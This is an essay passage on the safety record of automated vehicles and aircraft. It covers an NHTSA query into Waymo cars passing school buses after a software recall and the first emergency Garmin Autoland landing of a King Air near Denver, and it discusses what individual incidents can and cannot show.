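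On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo cars to find out whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete (*US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, Reuters report in Claims Journal, 2026). That majority is weaker evidence that the fix failed than it seems, because the period after the fix is much longer than the period before it. Suppose the cars had passed 10 school buses in the eight weeks before the fix and 15 in the 20 weeks after it. Then 60% of the incidents would have come after the fix, although the weekly rate had fallen from 1.25 to 0.75.

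Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post about the query, notes that the regulator marked the total number of incidents as confidential. It also quotes Waymo as saying it had received no citations since March, but citations cover only violations that somebody recorded and penalised, and the period includes the summer holidays. The NTSB has not yet announced a probable cause.

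A separate investigation concerns a Waymo car that struck a child on 23 January 2026 near a primary school in Santa Monica. According to NHTSA (2026), the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV while parents were dropping off their children, and had minor injuries. The case did not involve courtesy or local custom, and the remedy, if there is one, is to drive more slowly past anything that could hide a child. A car that responds in half a second and brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 8 m to stop from 8 m/s (29 km/h) and about 4 m from 5 m/s (18 km/h).

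### An aircraft that announces its plan and cannot change it

On the afternoon of the San Francisco power cut, an aircraft near Denver made the first emergency landing with Garmin Autoland. The system takes over when a pilot can no longer fly, chooses an airport and lands there. Garmin says more than 1,700 aircraft carry it (Sweeney and Ali, 2025, *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system*).

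AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* describes a twin-engined King Air, carrying two pilots and no passengers, that lost cabin pressure as it climbed out of Aspen through 23,000 feet. The pilots put on oxygen masks, and Autoland switched on automatically. They were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and did not know why the pressure had gone, so they left the system engaged and stood ready to take over. It flew the aircraft to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, broadcasting radio announcements along the way, then landed and stopped on the runway.

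The King Air's announcements were clear. One gave its call sign, its distance and direction from the airport, the runway, and the time until landing, which was 19 minutes. Few pilots at a small airport give that much notice. The tower controller told another pilot who was about to land to make a full stop, cleared the King Air to use any runway, and later held other traffic because the airport was closed.

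Yet the controller described the King Air to the other pilot as "nordo", meaning that it had no working radio. It was transmitting constantly, but nothing anybody said could change what it did. The FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview*, a notice about the first versions, which the agency certified in 2020, lists the system's limits. The system does not see or avoid other traffic, has no connection to the aircraft's collision-warning equipment, and does not change its route when a controller tells it to. It may land against the flow of traffic, does not detect people or vehicles on the runway, and stays on the runway after landing. It pauses for 25 seconds after its first distress call to give controllers time to move others out of the way.

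An aircraft under Autoland cannot yield to other traffic, so other pilots have to give way. Because they know this, they cannot exploit it. A driver can win the game of chicken in the same way, by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the window, but Autoland's priority is justified because the rules put an aircraft in distress ahead of all others. The arrangement depends on everyone else being able to hear the aircraft and move, and on emergencies being rare. If both worked as the FAA's notice describes, two aircraft in this mode that chose the same runway would announce the conflict, but neither would avoid it.

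The tower did most of the work of keeping other aircraft clear of the King Air that day. Autoland is designed to favor airports with a tower but can select one without. At an airport without a tower, it broadcasts on the common traffic frequency from about 12 miles out, and pilots who hear it can leave the pattern. A pilot with no radio gets no warning, and Autoland does not look for that pilot's aircraft, so avoiding a collision depends on that pilot seeing the King Air in time.

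The broadcast also wrongly gave "pilot incapacitation" as the reason for the landing, although both pilots were conscious throughout. Ryan's *Garmin Autoland Safely Lands King Air After Pilot Incapacitation* reported the incapacitation as fact, and so did ABC News before it corrected the story. Another crew heard one of the King Air's pilots say on the emergency frequency, apparently through an oxygen mask, that they had lost cabin pressure, but the automatic messages continued.

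The mistake was harmless because other people needed to know where the aircraft was going, and the messages gave its destination correctly. But listeners had no reason to doubt a clear statement from a machine, as with a car's display that lights up by mistake. A more cautious or a bolder system would have done no better. A message that left out the cause, as Autoland's first distress call does, would have been true whoever was at the controls. The FAA said it was investigating.

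### What a single case can prove

One well-documented case can refute a general claim. The January 2026 case showed that a car that stops and asks a human can still be unsafe around school buses. A case can also show exactly how a failure happened, which crash rates cannot. Waymo's engineers traced the autumn violations to a particular release and prediction, so they knew what to change. Without that explanation, regulators might have asked for a more cautious car, although the car had driven on in a mistaken effort to accommodate others.

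Individual cases are weak evidence of how often something happens. Twelve citations in 1,000 encounters with stopped buses would be a serious failure rate (1.2%), but in 100,000 encounters the rate would be 0.012%. NHTSA asked Waymo in December 2025 how many such encounters each of its cars had had, but the public recall report does not give the number. Reports also come mostly from places where somebody is watching. Austin has a long list of violations because its school buses carry cameras that film every car that passes.

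These records contain almost no evidence of people exploiting automated agents. The closest example is the drivers who crept forward in front of Google's car in 2009, and they might have done the same to a hesitant human driver. When a robotaxi today lets in a driver who cuts in front of it, neither the driver nor the company has a reason to report it.

Operators could measure the effects of their software changes, because they rarely update every car at once. The school-bus fix took 12 days to reach the whole fleet, so cars with the old and new software drove in the same cities during that time. If Waymo had introduced its assertive style in the same way and compared the two groups, it would know whether people cut in front of the more assertive cars less often. It has not published such a comparison.
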